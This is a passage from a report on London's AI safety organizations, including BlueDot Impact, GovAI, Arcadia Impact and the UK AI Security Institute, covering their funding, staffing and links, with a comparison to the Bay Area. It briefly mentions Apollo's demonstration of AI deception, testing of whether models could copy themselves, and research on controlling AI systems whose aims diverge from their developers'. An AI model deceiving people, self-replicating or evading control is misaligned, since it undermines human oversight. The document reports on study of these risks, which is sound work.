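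Even a well-run comparison can't show whether an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, and a view that the field has a greater shortage of senior mentors and experienced managers than of junior researchers. She suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final shortlist, and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

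## Governance organizations and London's other AI safety offices

LISA's training programmes mostly produce technical researchers, although Pivotal also takes people who work on governance. Much of London's other AI safety work, from introductory courses to research on regulation, now happens outside LISA. BlueDot Impact worked beside LISA's researchers for about three years and then moved its headquarters to San Francisco. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) moved to London from Oxford and took its own office. Arcadia Impact runs a cheaper coworking space but bases LASR Labs at LISA.

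### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot runs free online group courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, launched its first AI safety course in 2022 with 400 participants, and moved to London in 2023. By 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. It also runs in-person programmes and has given $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

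It isn't clear how BlueDot counts the people it has trained. Its timeline gives 400 participants for 2022 and 900 for 2023, 1,300 in total, but in its testimonial for LISA at about the end of that period, BlueDot claimed more than 2,000 graduates. It may also have been counting the Cambridge reading groups. BlueDot names some employers of its alumni but doesn't say how many alumni work in AI safety. Its figure of 10,000 also isn't comparable to alumni counts from full-time fellowships such as Pivotal's.

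Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* records a two-year grant of £3,867,018, or about $4.98 million. That is probably nearly all of the $5 million BlueDot says it raised in 2024, and more than Open Philanthropy's four public grants to LISA combined. BlueDot raised another $25 million in 2025 and has raised $71 million in all. It presumably raised most of the remaining $41 million in 2026, since it was very small before 2024.

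BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations* job advertisement, from before the move to San Francisco, says the London team had doubled from four people to eight in four months. BlueDot now has 20 staff, mostly in San Francisco and London, and plans to have 50 within a year.

Before leaving, BlueDot Impact invited people to a farewell at LISA. It wrote in the invitation, *BlueDot Leaving Party*, that most of its staff were going to San Francisco. It counted three years at LISA, starting with "the handful of us in Moorgate", then in Whitechapel and later Shoreditch. This supports the evidence that LISA's first office was in Whitechapel, although BlueDot, like Hoagy Cunningham, counted the earlier Moorgate workspace as part of LISA.

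BlueDot doesn't give an address for its remaining London staff. They may still have desks at LISA, where LASR Labs listed BlueDot in 2026.

In LISA's member testimonials, Will Saunter wrote that conversations with researchers at the office had helped BlueDot work out how its courses might make AI safer. He said BlueDot had also found extra facilitators there at the last minute for in-person workshops with the British government. A civil servant collaborating with BlueDot regularly worked from the office, he added, and could talk directly to safety researchers.

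The workshops are the most convincing example, because BlueDot had thousands of contacts online but needed people who knew the subject and could get to a workshop in London at short notice. Of the LISA members who wrote testimonials, only Saunter was not on LISA's advisory board, though his colleague Jamie Bernardi apparently was.

### GovAI

GovAI began in Oxford in 2016 and studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It was first part of the university, then a project of Effective Ventures, and became fully independent in 2024.

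AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but governments can't tell from a test score how much danger the public is in. In a recent GovAI report, Luca Righetti built a risk model to connect the two. He assumed that AI increased the share of science graduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, equivalent to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

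GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains why the organization planned to move to London. GovAI expected the city to offer more people to hire, easier access to policymakers and closer links with other civil society organizations, but acknowledged that moving would disrupt its staff. It moved to King's Cross in April 2025 and held a launch party in June for people from universities, companies, government and the rest of the field. It has since started a visitors' programme and experimented with offering coworking space, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

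The new office was expensive. GovAI's spending on facilities and equipment rose from roughly $600,000 in 2024 (about 10% of its $6.07 million budget) to about $2.4 million in 2025 (about 20% of $11.9 million), although the 2025 figure included the one-off cost of fitting out the office. LISA's basic annual budget, including staff, was about half the 2025 figure. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, counting people in visiting positions, so it could afford to create its own hub, which few of the groups at LISA could have done.

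#### The 2025 fellowships

GovAI's fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and attend seminars. In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in Britain, starting in January and July, and its first in Washington, DC, starting in October.

GovAI reports 74 fellows for 2025 in one place and 81 in another. The higher number fits better with its other figures. GovAI describes the 2025 total as a 125% increase from 36 fellows in 2024, which gives 81. It also calls its target of about 100 fellows for 2026 an increase of nearly 25%.

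GovAI doesn't publish a separate number for London. If the three cohorts were the same size, each had about 25 to 27 people, and the two British ones had about 50 in total. GovAI says both worked in its new London office, but the January fellows must have finished, or nearly finished, by the time it moved there in April. The July cohort was probably the first to spend its whole fellowship at King's Cross.

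GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and accepted fewer than one in 200. Some people may have applied more than once.

Fellows from 2025 went on to AISI, think tanks, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but GovAI doesn't say how many went to each. Its best figure on careers is that about 60% of alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. This is more informative than LASR Labs' 90%, because GovAI says when it measured people's jobs and doesn't count temporary roles, further study or jobs in other parts of AI safety. GovAI reported the figure before anyone from the 2025 cohorts had been out of the fellowship for a year, so the figure can't show whether moving to London helped. GovAI also doesn't compare its alumni with rejected applicants.

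Alumni who answered an earlier survey thought, on average, that the GovAI fellowship had put their careers a year ahead and increased their future impact by 50%. People who enjoyed a fellowship may overestimate both effects. Alumni also credited GovAI with expanding their professional networks, which should be easier in London because more potential employers and collaborators are nearby.

GovAI held another London fellowship in the summer of 2026. AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026* lists a £12,000 stipend for the research track. GovAI also planned a track for people with experience in areas such as communications, fundraising and operations, because it thought the field needed more than researchers.

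### Arcadia Impact

Arcadia's office began as a project of University College London's effective altruism group. Both the organization and the office used the name LEAH, short for London EA Hub, until the organization became Arcadia Impact around the start of 2024. The office has since become Impact First. Arcadia also has a project called Safe AI London, which is easy to confuse with LISA because LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd.

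When Arcadia Impact announced its new name, a reader asked when to send people to Arcadia rather than LISA. Arcadia replied that the two had no official connection and hadn't worked together. It said its events were for students and young professionals new to AI safety, while LISA was more for people already doing relevant research. Most people at Arcadia's office came as individuals, whereas LISA housed organizations and training programmes. A few people had signed up to both offices.

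The distinction between newcomers and researchers has since weakened. In a later interview with Gergő Gaspar, Arcadia's co-director Joe Hardie said that Arcadia was giving more attention to experienced professionals, partly because ChatGPT had interested more of them in AI safety. LISA has held an evening of short talks and speed networking for professionals considering a move into the field. The invitation, *How can I make AI go well?*, gives priority to people who don't already have AI safety jobs.

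Hardie said the offices differed mainly in size and price. LISA was bigger and used many of its desks for programmes, including Arcadia's own LASR Labs. Arcadia's space usually couldn't fit large programmes, but it tried to charge less. More than half of the people using Arcadia's space were the only ones there from their organization. Someone working alone on a small grant might find it more suitable, particularly as LISA had dropped its individual resident membership by December 2025.

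Arcadia had seven full-time staff and a core budget of about $1.6 million when Hardie gave the interview. Hardie worried about how heavily it relied on Open Philanthropy, its main funder. Arcadia ran several programmes besides LASR Labs. The Orion AI Governance Initiative gave students with a policy background a full-time, week-long course on how AI works, including some of the mathematics. Another programme recruited software engineers to help develop Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. About 40 students took part in one round of Arcadia's part-time research groups, which also covered animal welfare and global health.

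These programmes left little time for Safe AI London. It had once run reading groups, but by then it was mainly a website and newsletter.

### Other offices in 2026

London had at least three other offices used for AI safety work in 2026, besides LISA and government premises.

| Location | Operator | Main users | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's Cross | GovAI | Staff, fellows and visiting researchers | Governance research, training and events |
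| Central London | Arcadia Impact | Arcadia staff, independent workers and very small teams | Low-cost coworking for AI safety and other causes |
| Central Street, near Old Street | MATS, in a Fora coworking space | MATS staff and fellows | Research fellowships |

The table leaves out Apollo and BlueDot, whose current London addresses are unclear.

AI companies have much larger offices in London, though safety is only part of what they do there. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 200 people in the city and was moving to an 88,500-square-foot office in King's Cross with room for more than twice as many. Researchers and policy staff will share it with engineering, sales and other teams, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on the lease. Anthropic also had about 200 people in London, at 107 Cheapside. It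 has leased 158,000 square feet near King's Cross, with room for more than 800 people, according to CoStar's *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic*. Google DeepMind is also nearby.

GovAI therefore has three leading AI companies as neighbours, or soon will. LISA is two Underground stops away at Old Street.

### Whether technical and policy people work together

The policy worker who commented on LISA's announcement wanted a shared venue for practical reasons. Some buildings' visitor rules make meetings difficult to arrange. The commenter had often travelled to London and visited four or five places in a day, and had found that a bad venue could damage a meeting that took months to organize.

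The commenter also wanted LISA to treat its planned split of 70% technical and 30% non-technical people as a flexible goal, arguing that policymakers need legal and political researchers to present technical findings realistically. LISA's team replied that residents could host visitors and that bringing different experts together was enormously valuable, but it didn't offer policy people a larger share of the places. It doesn't seem to have published the actual mix since.

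The civil servant who worked with BlueDot could ask a researcher a question without arranging a meeting, which is a good example of what the commenter had in mind. But this is one person, and BlueDot didn't describe any decision or policy that changed as a result.

At King's Cross, GovAI mostly brings the two groups together at events. The minister for AI and online safety, a Google DeepMind researcher and AISI's chief technology officer all spoke at one in November 2025. People can make useful contacts at these events, but attending the same talk doesn't mean they work together.

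Joint papers are better evidence. In 2024 GovAI and AISI published work together on safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a company might argue that it can release a model because the model isn't good enough at hacking to increase the risk much. Technical researchers have to measure the model's hacking ability, and somebody has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. GovAI did this work while its main office was still in Oxford. It also lent staff to AISI and helped it run a conference for 100 people.

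Alan Chan, who works on AI agents at GovAI, has written at least three papers with Lewis Hammond, one of the visiting researchers who gave LISA a testimonial. At least two of these papers came out before GovAI moved to London. Technical and policy researchers do work together, but they can do so from different cities when they share a project.

A shared office should matter more before a project starts, when a policy researcher just wants to know whether a test result means what it appears to mean. GovAI's researchers don't work at LISA, so they can't ask someone at the next desk there. Apollo has less of this problem because it employs governance researchers alongside the people who run its evaluations.

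## The UK AI Security Institute and the office

The British government also wanted its officials to have easy access to AI researchers, and in 2023 it began hiring them. That team is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff. By comparison, LISA's building has room for 120 people. AISI has worked with Apollo Research and hired people from LISA, but AISI and LISA don't appear to have a formal agreement or to have paid each other.

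### From taskforce to institute

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of a new government AI taskforce in June 2023. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and he had paused his PhD to join that April. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral body had to evaluate frontier models because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

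Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. The measure is crude because one professor can add as much as several younger researchers. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

In late October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that an AI Safety Institute (AISI) would continue the taskforce's work over the longer term. He hosted the first AI Safety Summit the following week, and nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that this testing had started by February, when AISI had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*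 gave the team's size as more than 30 in the run-up to the Seoul summit that May. By the end of March 2026, AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026).

While it was still part of DSIT, the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year. LISA's largest known grant would have paid for about a week of that. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and says that its American equivalent gets $10 million a year. The column also says that AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025. This was probably a multi-year settlement rather than extra money, since it would cover a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year.

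HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million from the autumn 2026 Budget but does not specify over what period. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

On his first day as prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Jade Leung did step down as AISI's full-time chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, but the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances.

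AISI has had more access to AI companies and ministers than any of LISA's members. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Luke Cavanaugh had an indirect link to AISI, as he was a summer fellow at GovAI, which has lent AISI staff. At the end of November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham then committed to pushing for major AI safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The letter was probably only part of the reason, because a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also just alarmed the government.

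### Apollo and the taskforce

Apollo's partnership with the taskforce is the best-documented link between AISI and anyone at LISA. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced it on 30 October 2023, in its second progress report, along with a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for sharing data and models. The two additions brought the number of partners to 11. The taskforce said it had already been working with Apollo on the risk that people could lose control of AI systems. That risk was one of four subjects the taskforce chose for its demonstrations at the summit, and Apollo's demonstration of deception would have fitted under it.

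The taskforce published no terms for the partnership and didn't say whether it paid Apollo. LISA still described Apollo as a partner of the institute in early 2024, so the relationship probably outlasted the summit.

Apollo Research was also advising the taskforce on its future, and published *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) nineteen days before the government announced the partnership. Officials can reasonably ask specialists for advice, but Apollo stood to gain if the government did more of the kind of testing it specialized in.

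Apollo was working from Whitechapel with other AI safety teams that autumn, probably at LISA, but there is no sign that the office brought Apollo and the taskforce together. Apollo had planned to advise lawmakers since its launch, and it may simply have answered the taskforce's public invitation in September for more organizations to get in touch.

The government, like Apollo, MATS and LISA, had some claim to *The Reversal Curse*. In its October announcement, the taskforce listed the paper among recent publications by its "research team and partners". It may have included the paper because of its link to Apollo or to one of the taskforce's own recruits.

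### Hires, supervisors and talks

Fox and colleagues named AISI among the employers that had hired LISA's residents by early 2024. They had little reason to invent this, and AISI was hiring quickly, so at least one resident very probably moved there. The number must have been small, because AISI had only 23 technical researchers at the time and Hogarth had recruited many of his first researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and American safety organizations.

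LASR Labs, Pivotal and GovAI also list AISI as an employer of their alumni. These lists are good evidence that people have gone from the programmes to AISI, but they don't show how many.

There is more specific evidence that AISI staff help to train people at LISA. They have supervised LASR Labs teams and given careers talks to ARENA participants. The talks are a much weaker connection than twelve weeks of supervision, but there is little doubt that they happened, because ARENA reported them in accounts of particular courses. AISI staff may also mentor MATS fellows, but MATS has its own London office, so this would be little evidence of a current connection to LISA.

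GovAI and Arcadia Impact work more closely with AISI than LISA does. GovAI has published research with AISI, and Arcadia Impact recruits engineers to work on AISI's evaluation software. The organizations and programmes in LISA's building provide most of its connection to AISI.

### Agreements and money

LISA was not one of the 11 partners the taskforce had named by the end of October 2023. The number of partners had passed 20 by February 2024, but Hogarth named only three of the new ones, so LISA's absence from his list is weaker evidence that it was not a partner. Fox and colleagues wrote around then that they wanted to strengthen their "partnerships" with the institute and with several shared offices, including Constellation and Trajan House. They gave no details of any existing agreement with the institute.

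Small payments from AISI to LISA are harder to rule out, because LISA's accounts leave out turnover and wouldn't show a few thousand pounds for a room or some desks. But AISI has not been a major public funder of LISA in the way Open Philanthropy has. LISA's 2025 advertisement for a chief executive mentioned government schemes, which suggests that LISA hoped for public money but didn't yet rely on it.

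AISI gives grants to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund offering up to £200,000 a project. AISI has also listed grants to teams at universities such as Edinburgh, Cambridge and King's College London, one of them working with two robotics and maritime companies. Researchers at LISA could win similar grants through their employers. LISA might then receive some of the money as desk fees, but AISI would be paying for the research, not the office.

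AISI's largest known grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. It started with £15 million from AISI and other funders, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. In February 2026, AISI announced the first grantees and said new funders had raised the total to £27 million.

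One of the original funders is listed as "SafeAI". Despite the similar name, LISA (legally Safe AI London Ltd) is very unlikely to have been funding other people's research, because it was looking for money to cover its own costs.

### LISA's case that it was not redundant

In early 2024, Fox and colleagues described LISA and the new AISI as complementary, and gave Apollo's partnership as an example. They wrote that AISI concentrated on evaluating frontier models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research, and called it "a misconception" that AISI might make LISA redundant.

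Apollo was an odd example because its main work was evaluating models. The partnership showed that people at LISA and in government could cooperate on the same kind of research, not that they divided the work between them.

AISI was already planning to move beyond evaluations. In his February report, Hogarth promised foundational safety research and announced that Geoffrey Irving would join as a research director. Irving was best known for work on debate, a proposed way of supervising very capable AI systems by having them argue with each other in front of a human judge. LISA had said it would host this kind of research.

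By 2026, AISI listed alignment and control among its research areas. Control means overseeing an AI system well enough to prevent harm even if its aims differ somewhat from its developers'. The Alignment Project pays researchers outside the big companies, as LISA had hoped to do with its ten planned fellowships. The project awards grants rather than fellowships, but its £27 million would pay for more than 300 of the fellowships LISA planned.

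The division by subject has therefore largely disappeared. AISI and LISA now differ more in what they can offer a researcher. AISI can provide unreleased models and a lot of computing power. It also has direct access to ministers, who can influence its priorities. LISA can give a visitor a desk for a few weeks or house a training course, and the people who work there can pursue an idea without persuading the government that it matters. They can also criticize the government's approach more freely than civil servants can.

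LISA's charitable purposes require it to publish the useful results of any research it conducts. AISI also publishes many papers and tools, but some of its work is for allied governments. Lloyd (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer in Parliament, that AISI shared information with Britain's security partners about AI capabilities that affected national security. A researcher who wants to publish everything would be better off working outside AISI.

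LISA was right that AISI didn't make it redundant, but the better reason is that LISA is mainly an office, and AISI doesn't offer desks to several small employers or host three training programmes. AISI's research could make some of the projects at LISA less necessary, but that is for the organizations doing them and their funders to consider.

### Whether AISI takes people from small organizations

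Every researcher AISI hires is one that a small organization can't. How much this matters depends on whether the researcher is new or experienced.

AISI's technical staff grew by about 77 between February 2024 and March 2026, or roughly 36 a year, excluding replacement hires. ARENA and Pivotal alone took in about 100 people at LISA in the first half of 2026. Even if AISI filled all its new posts from these two programmes, most participants would have to look elsewhere. But AISI has created many of the salaried jobs that an office couldn't provide.

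Experienced researchers are harder to replace. AISI says its technical staff come from leading companies, universities and non-profits. If it hired a senior person from a team of four, the team would lose a quarter of its staff and possibly its only mentor. The team might also have to delay hiring juniors, which would make the shortage of jobs slightly worse.

The government's taskforce admitted in October 2023, though, that it couldn't compete with AI companies on pay and had to rely on its mission to attract people. Apollo paid well by 2025 and could presumably keep most of the staff it wanted, but a researcher living on a six-month grant would find a government salary much more tempting. LISA should welcome such a move, since it already counted industry jobs as successes.

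AISI also gives people a reason to stay in London, since those who can't move to California now have another large employer to apply to. GovAI and LISA both cited access to government as one reason to be in London, but neither relied on AISI alone, because Google DeepMind and Parliament were also there.

Cavanaugh and Singer go further and credit AISI with the growth of a British AI assurance industry that employs more than 12,500 people. Assurance firms check and certify AI systems for customers. AISI may have helped some of them, but it probably did not create most of those jobs, because the government could already find British AI companies such as Faculty and Advai to work with in 2023, when the taskforce was a few months old.

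Being near AISI isn't enough to keep every organization in London. BlueDot has moved its headquarters to San Francisco, where Apollo has expanded and AISI has opened an office. AISI has probably added more safety researchers to London than it has taken from small organizations, mainly because there were so few salaried safety jobs before. Figures on where its staff worked previously, and what they would have done otherwise, would be much better evidence than the numbers it publishes.

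### The network behind British policy in 2023

Some critics say that a small group of people who knew each other, and often shared funders, had too much influence over British AI policy in 2023. The taskforce's early choices give this some support. Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, now called METR, became one of the taskforce's first partners. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were also partners, and people with experience at both joined the taskforce's staff. At least two of the 11 partners, Apollo and Redwood, had received money from Open Philanthropy.

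After a trip to the Bay Area in October 2023, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join". Personal contacts are a quick way to recruit specialists, but they tend to bring in people who already agree with each other.

The overlap could have affected which dangers the government took seriously. The taskforce helped decide what delegates from 28 countries saw at the summit, and two of its four demonstration topics were loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A different group might have given more time to discrimination, jobs or the market power of AI companies, although the taskforce did include societal harm.

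The usual reply is that few other people had the expertise. DSIT had begun with one frontier AI researcher, and the summit was months away. METR had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt. Very few organizations had done that kind of testing, so excluding those with ties to the AI safety movement would have excluded much of the relevant experience.

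The network was also more varied than the criticism suggests. Most of the 11 partners weren't AI safety organizations of this kind. They included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits; Gryphon Scientific, which worked on biosecurity; and the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public more say over technology. Three of the seven original advisers worked in national security, and another was a family doctor who chaired the body representing Britain's medical royal colleges.

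The reply is convincing on who should test a model for dangerous capabilities, but less so on who should decide which risks deserve the government's attention. Many economists, lawyers and civil society groups knew enough to contribute to that decision without having tested a frontier model. The taskforce applied DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest rules, but these are better suited to identifying financial interests than shared assumptions.

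LISA can't have created this network, since the taskforce began work before the office opened, though it may have strengthened ties within the London part. If an official wanted a second opinion on Apollo's results, some of the nearest experts would have shared a building and a main funder with Apollo. They might still have disagreed with Apollo, but the official would have had good reason to also ask someone further away.

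### From "safety" to "security"

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. "Security" usually suggests protection from criminals and hostile states, so people worried that AISI would neglect other harms, such as discrimination or accidents. The announcement gave them some reason to worry. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a copy of the press release, AISI was getting a new team on criminal misuse and working more closely with the national security community.

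The government answered that the institute's purpose had not changed. Ten days after the change, Kyle (2025) said in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, that national security and protection from crime remained priorities. In July, Clark (2025) described the remit broadly in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* as researching the risks of advanced AI, studying their possible impacts and developing ways to reduce them.

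AISI's later work mostly supports this answer. In February 2024, it planned to test for misuse, societal impacts, autonomous behaviour and weak safeguards. Two years later, it still worked on autonomy and safeguards, and had added alignment and control, which deal directly with AI systems that cause harm without a human attacker. It also studied how AI systems influence people. In June 2026, for example, it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

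The worry about discrimination is better founded. AISI's 2026 list of example research areas doesn't mention discrimination, and the nearest topics are human influence and society's resilience as AI spreads through critical sectors. But part of this change came before the institute was renamed. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, joined the taskforce in October 2023 and had stepped back by the following February, a year before the government dropped the word "safety" from the name. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took charge of the work on societal impacts. The list also doesn't show how many people work on each topic, so AISI could have moved staff towards crime and national security without removing a topic.

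## London and the Bay Area compared

Around March 2023, six months before LISA opened, the careers charity 80,000 Hours was advertising 112 jobs in AI safety and policy. San Francisco had 61 (54%) and London had 16 (14%), according to a count someone posted in the forum discussion *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*. The other 35 were elsewhere or remote.

London has gained many safety jobs since then, but the whole field has grown too. Whether the balance has shifted depends on how many safety researchers each place has now, where London's researchers would otherwise work, and which place has the money and the senior people.

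### How many people work in each place

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety researchers by city. For London, a few employers' figures give a rough minimum. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in March 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic had around 60 safety researchers among its 200 or more London employees, according to a LinkedIn post by its regional head, Pip White, cited in Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025.

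These add up to about 200 people, not counting Apollo, Google DeepMind's safety researchers or anyone at LISA. The total is rough, because GovAI's figure includes visitors and operations staff, and some people at both GovAI and AISI work outside London. It is still large for the field. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people worldwide worked full time on alignment.

Safety staff in the Bay Area are harder to count because OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered there, don't seem to publish the size of their safety teams by office. An older list of leading employers in Cold Takes' *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* places AISI in London, the evaluation group METR in Berkeley, and the big AI companies' safety jobs in both San Francisco and London.

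Some surveys and job boards cover both London and the Bay Area, but none specifically counts people working on AI safety. In the *EA Survey 2024* of people involved in effective altruism, Elsey and Moss found slightly more respondents in London than in the Bay Area. They warned that keen local organizers can raise a city's share by urging members to respond, and many of the people surveyed don't work on AI. *AI Engineering* (2026), a one-day snapshot of an online job board, lists far more AI jobs in general in the Bay Area than in London, although it leaves out 1,519 jobs whose locations were hard to classify.

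| What was counted | Date | Bay Area | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and policy jobs advertised by 80,000 Hours | About March 2023 | 54% (San Francisco only) | 14% |
| Respondents to the effective altruism survey | 2024 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Scholars on the MATS extension | April–July 2024 | 11% | 45% |
| AI jobs of all kinds | April 2026 | 48.2% | 5.6% |

San Francisco had about four jobs for every one in London in the safety count, and the Bay Area had nearly nine in the general count. London may therefore be stronger in AI safety than in AI as a whole, but the two counts are three years apart and come from different job boards.

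The MATS figures strongly favour London, partly because MATS chose to base the extension and its research managers there. The main programme's split is biased towards Berkeley, where MATS has historically mostly run it. Neither split shows which city researchers would choose if MATS offered them the same thing in both. MATS doesn't appear to have published a more recent split for the extension.

The best evidence of a shift comes from later job advertisements. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers the safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. AISI, which didn't exist at the start of that period, posted 215 of them, or about 6%. The analysis doesn't divide the jobs by city. If London and San Francisco had kept their 14% and 54% shares of all the other postings, AISI's would have raised London's share to about 19% and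 lowered San Francisco's to 51%. This estimate is crude because one advertisement can cover several hires, not all of AISI's jobs are in London, and AI companies may have changed where they recruit. It suggests that AISI alone made a noticeable difference to London's share but left San Francisco well ahead.

### Where London's researchers would otherwise be

An extra researcher in London may be someone who would otherwise have worked on the same problem in California, or someone who would have left the field. Funders should care much more about the second case, but nobody seems to have asked London's safety researchers which applies to them.

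The closest survey predates LISA and covers AI researchers in general. *Skilled and Mobile* describes its 524 respondents, all of whom had papers accepted at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* reports that nearly 60% of respondents outside the United States thought they had more than a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The figure for Britain was 35%. One in four is a low threshold, and respondents could choose both countries. Still, about 40% of those outside the United States thought they probably wouldn't move there, and more jobs in Berkeley would do little for most of them.

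Participants in the 2023 forum discussion disagreed about how much this should matter. One asked why anyone who thought AI might be the most consequential event in history would refuse to move to help. Another replied that an employer who believed this should be willing to hire remotely, because willingness to move is a poor guide to ability. A former Bay Area resident had been very unhappy there because of the social scene, cost, transport and homelessness, and assumed London would be about as bad. A Londoner who had visited the Bay Area thought London was better on all four. In *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, a contributor added that people who move can lose nearly all their social connections, and that some talented researchers won't take the risk.

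Age probably matters too. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that students and recent graduates can move to the Bay Area fairly easily, while people in mid-career often can't, however worried they are about AI. If so, a second hub should be most useful for recruiting experienced people, whom the field seems to need more than juniors. But most programmes at LISA are for people near the start of a research career.

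The MATS scholars who worked at LISA in 2024 provide partial evidence on whether people use LISA instead of an office in California. Most had presumably just spent ten weeks in Berkeley, so they were able and willing to go to California for a while. Without LISA, most would probably have worked remotely rather than in California, as 16 others in the cohort did anyway.

Anthropic could presumably have brought some of its 60 London safety researchers to San Francisco to do similar work. AISI may have drawn people the other way. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that it recruited technical staff from American AI developers to work temporarily in the British government. He gives no numbers, and he runs a company that would benefit if the government funded more projects like AISI. Some of those recruits may also have been working in London already, since American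 companies had offices there.

### Work visas

The H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates, requires an employer to sponsor it. In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation, set to expire after a year unless extended, requiring employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B workers coming from abroad. That is about what LISA had expected one of its year-long fellowships to cost. A large AI company could have paid the fee easily, but a small non-profit would have struggled, so the fee gave small organizations, the kind LISA was set up to house, an extra reason to hire outside America.

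Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) reports that tighter US rules on foreign students and Trump's disputes with leading universities had led some researchers to consider other countries. This could affect both hubs for years, because AI researchers often stay in the country where they earned their degrees.

Training programmes can avoid the H-1B, as MATS does by using J-1 exchange visas, though a fellow who then gets a permanent job in California will usually need a different visa. Fellows on a J-1 must also take part full time. Those who need part-time hours can work remotely or from Britain.

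Britain has several visa routes that don't require a job offer. Chatham House mentions the Global Talent visa, for leaders and potential leaders in their field, and the Innovator Founder visa. Another is the High Potential Individual visa, for recent graduates of certain foreign universities. A commenter on *Where should a junior EA computer scientist go* believed it was easier to get than an employer's sponsorship, but noted that the list of universities included Amsterdam and not Ghent, so an equally able researcher could miss out because of where they studied. A British visa lasting several years can also cost thousands of pounds, largely because applicants pay a health surcharge in advance.

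These routes make London considerably easier than Berkeley for a researcher who wants to join or start a small organization. They are less helpful to someone who has a MATS place but can't enter America, because MATS doesn't help with British visas.

### Money, mentors and senior jobs

London's main financial advantage is the British government, which pays for AISI and for particular research projects. But it hasn't been a major funder of the small organizations and training programmes around LISA, which have relied mostly on American philanthropy. Open Philanthropy paid for much of LISA and also supported Apollo, BlueDot, LASR Labs and Arcadia. Nobody in Britain has shown that they would replace this money if Open Philanthropy's grantmakers lost interest in London.

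Private investment is more mixed. Chatham House thought in 2025 that Britain's investors were too cautious and that its universities demanded too large a stake in companies founded by their students. But MoneyWeek's *London's King's Cross* reports that British start-ups raised $7.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 74% of it for AI. Probably little of that money went to safety. Apollo, the best known of LISA's early members, became an American company when it took investors' money.

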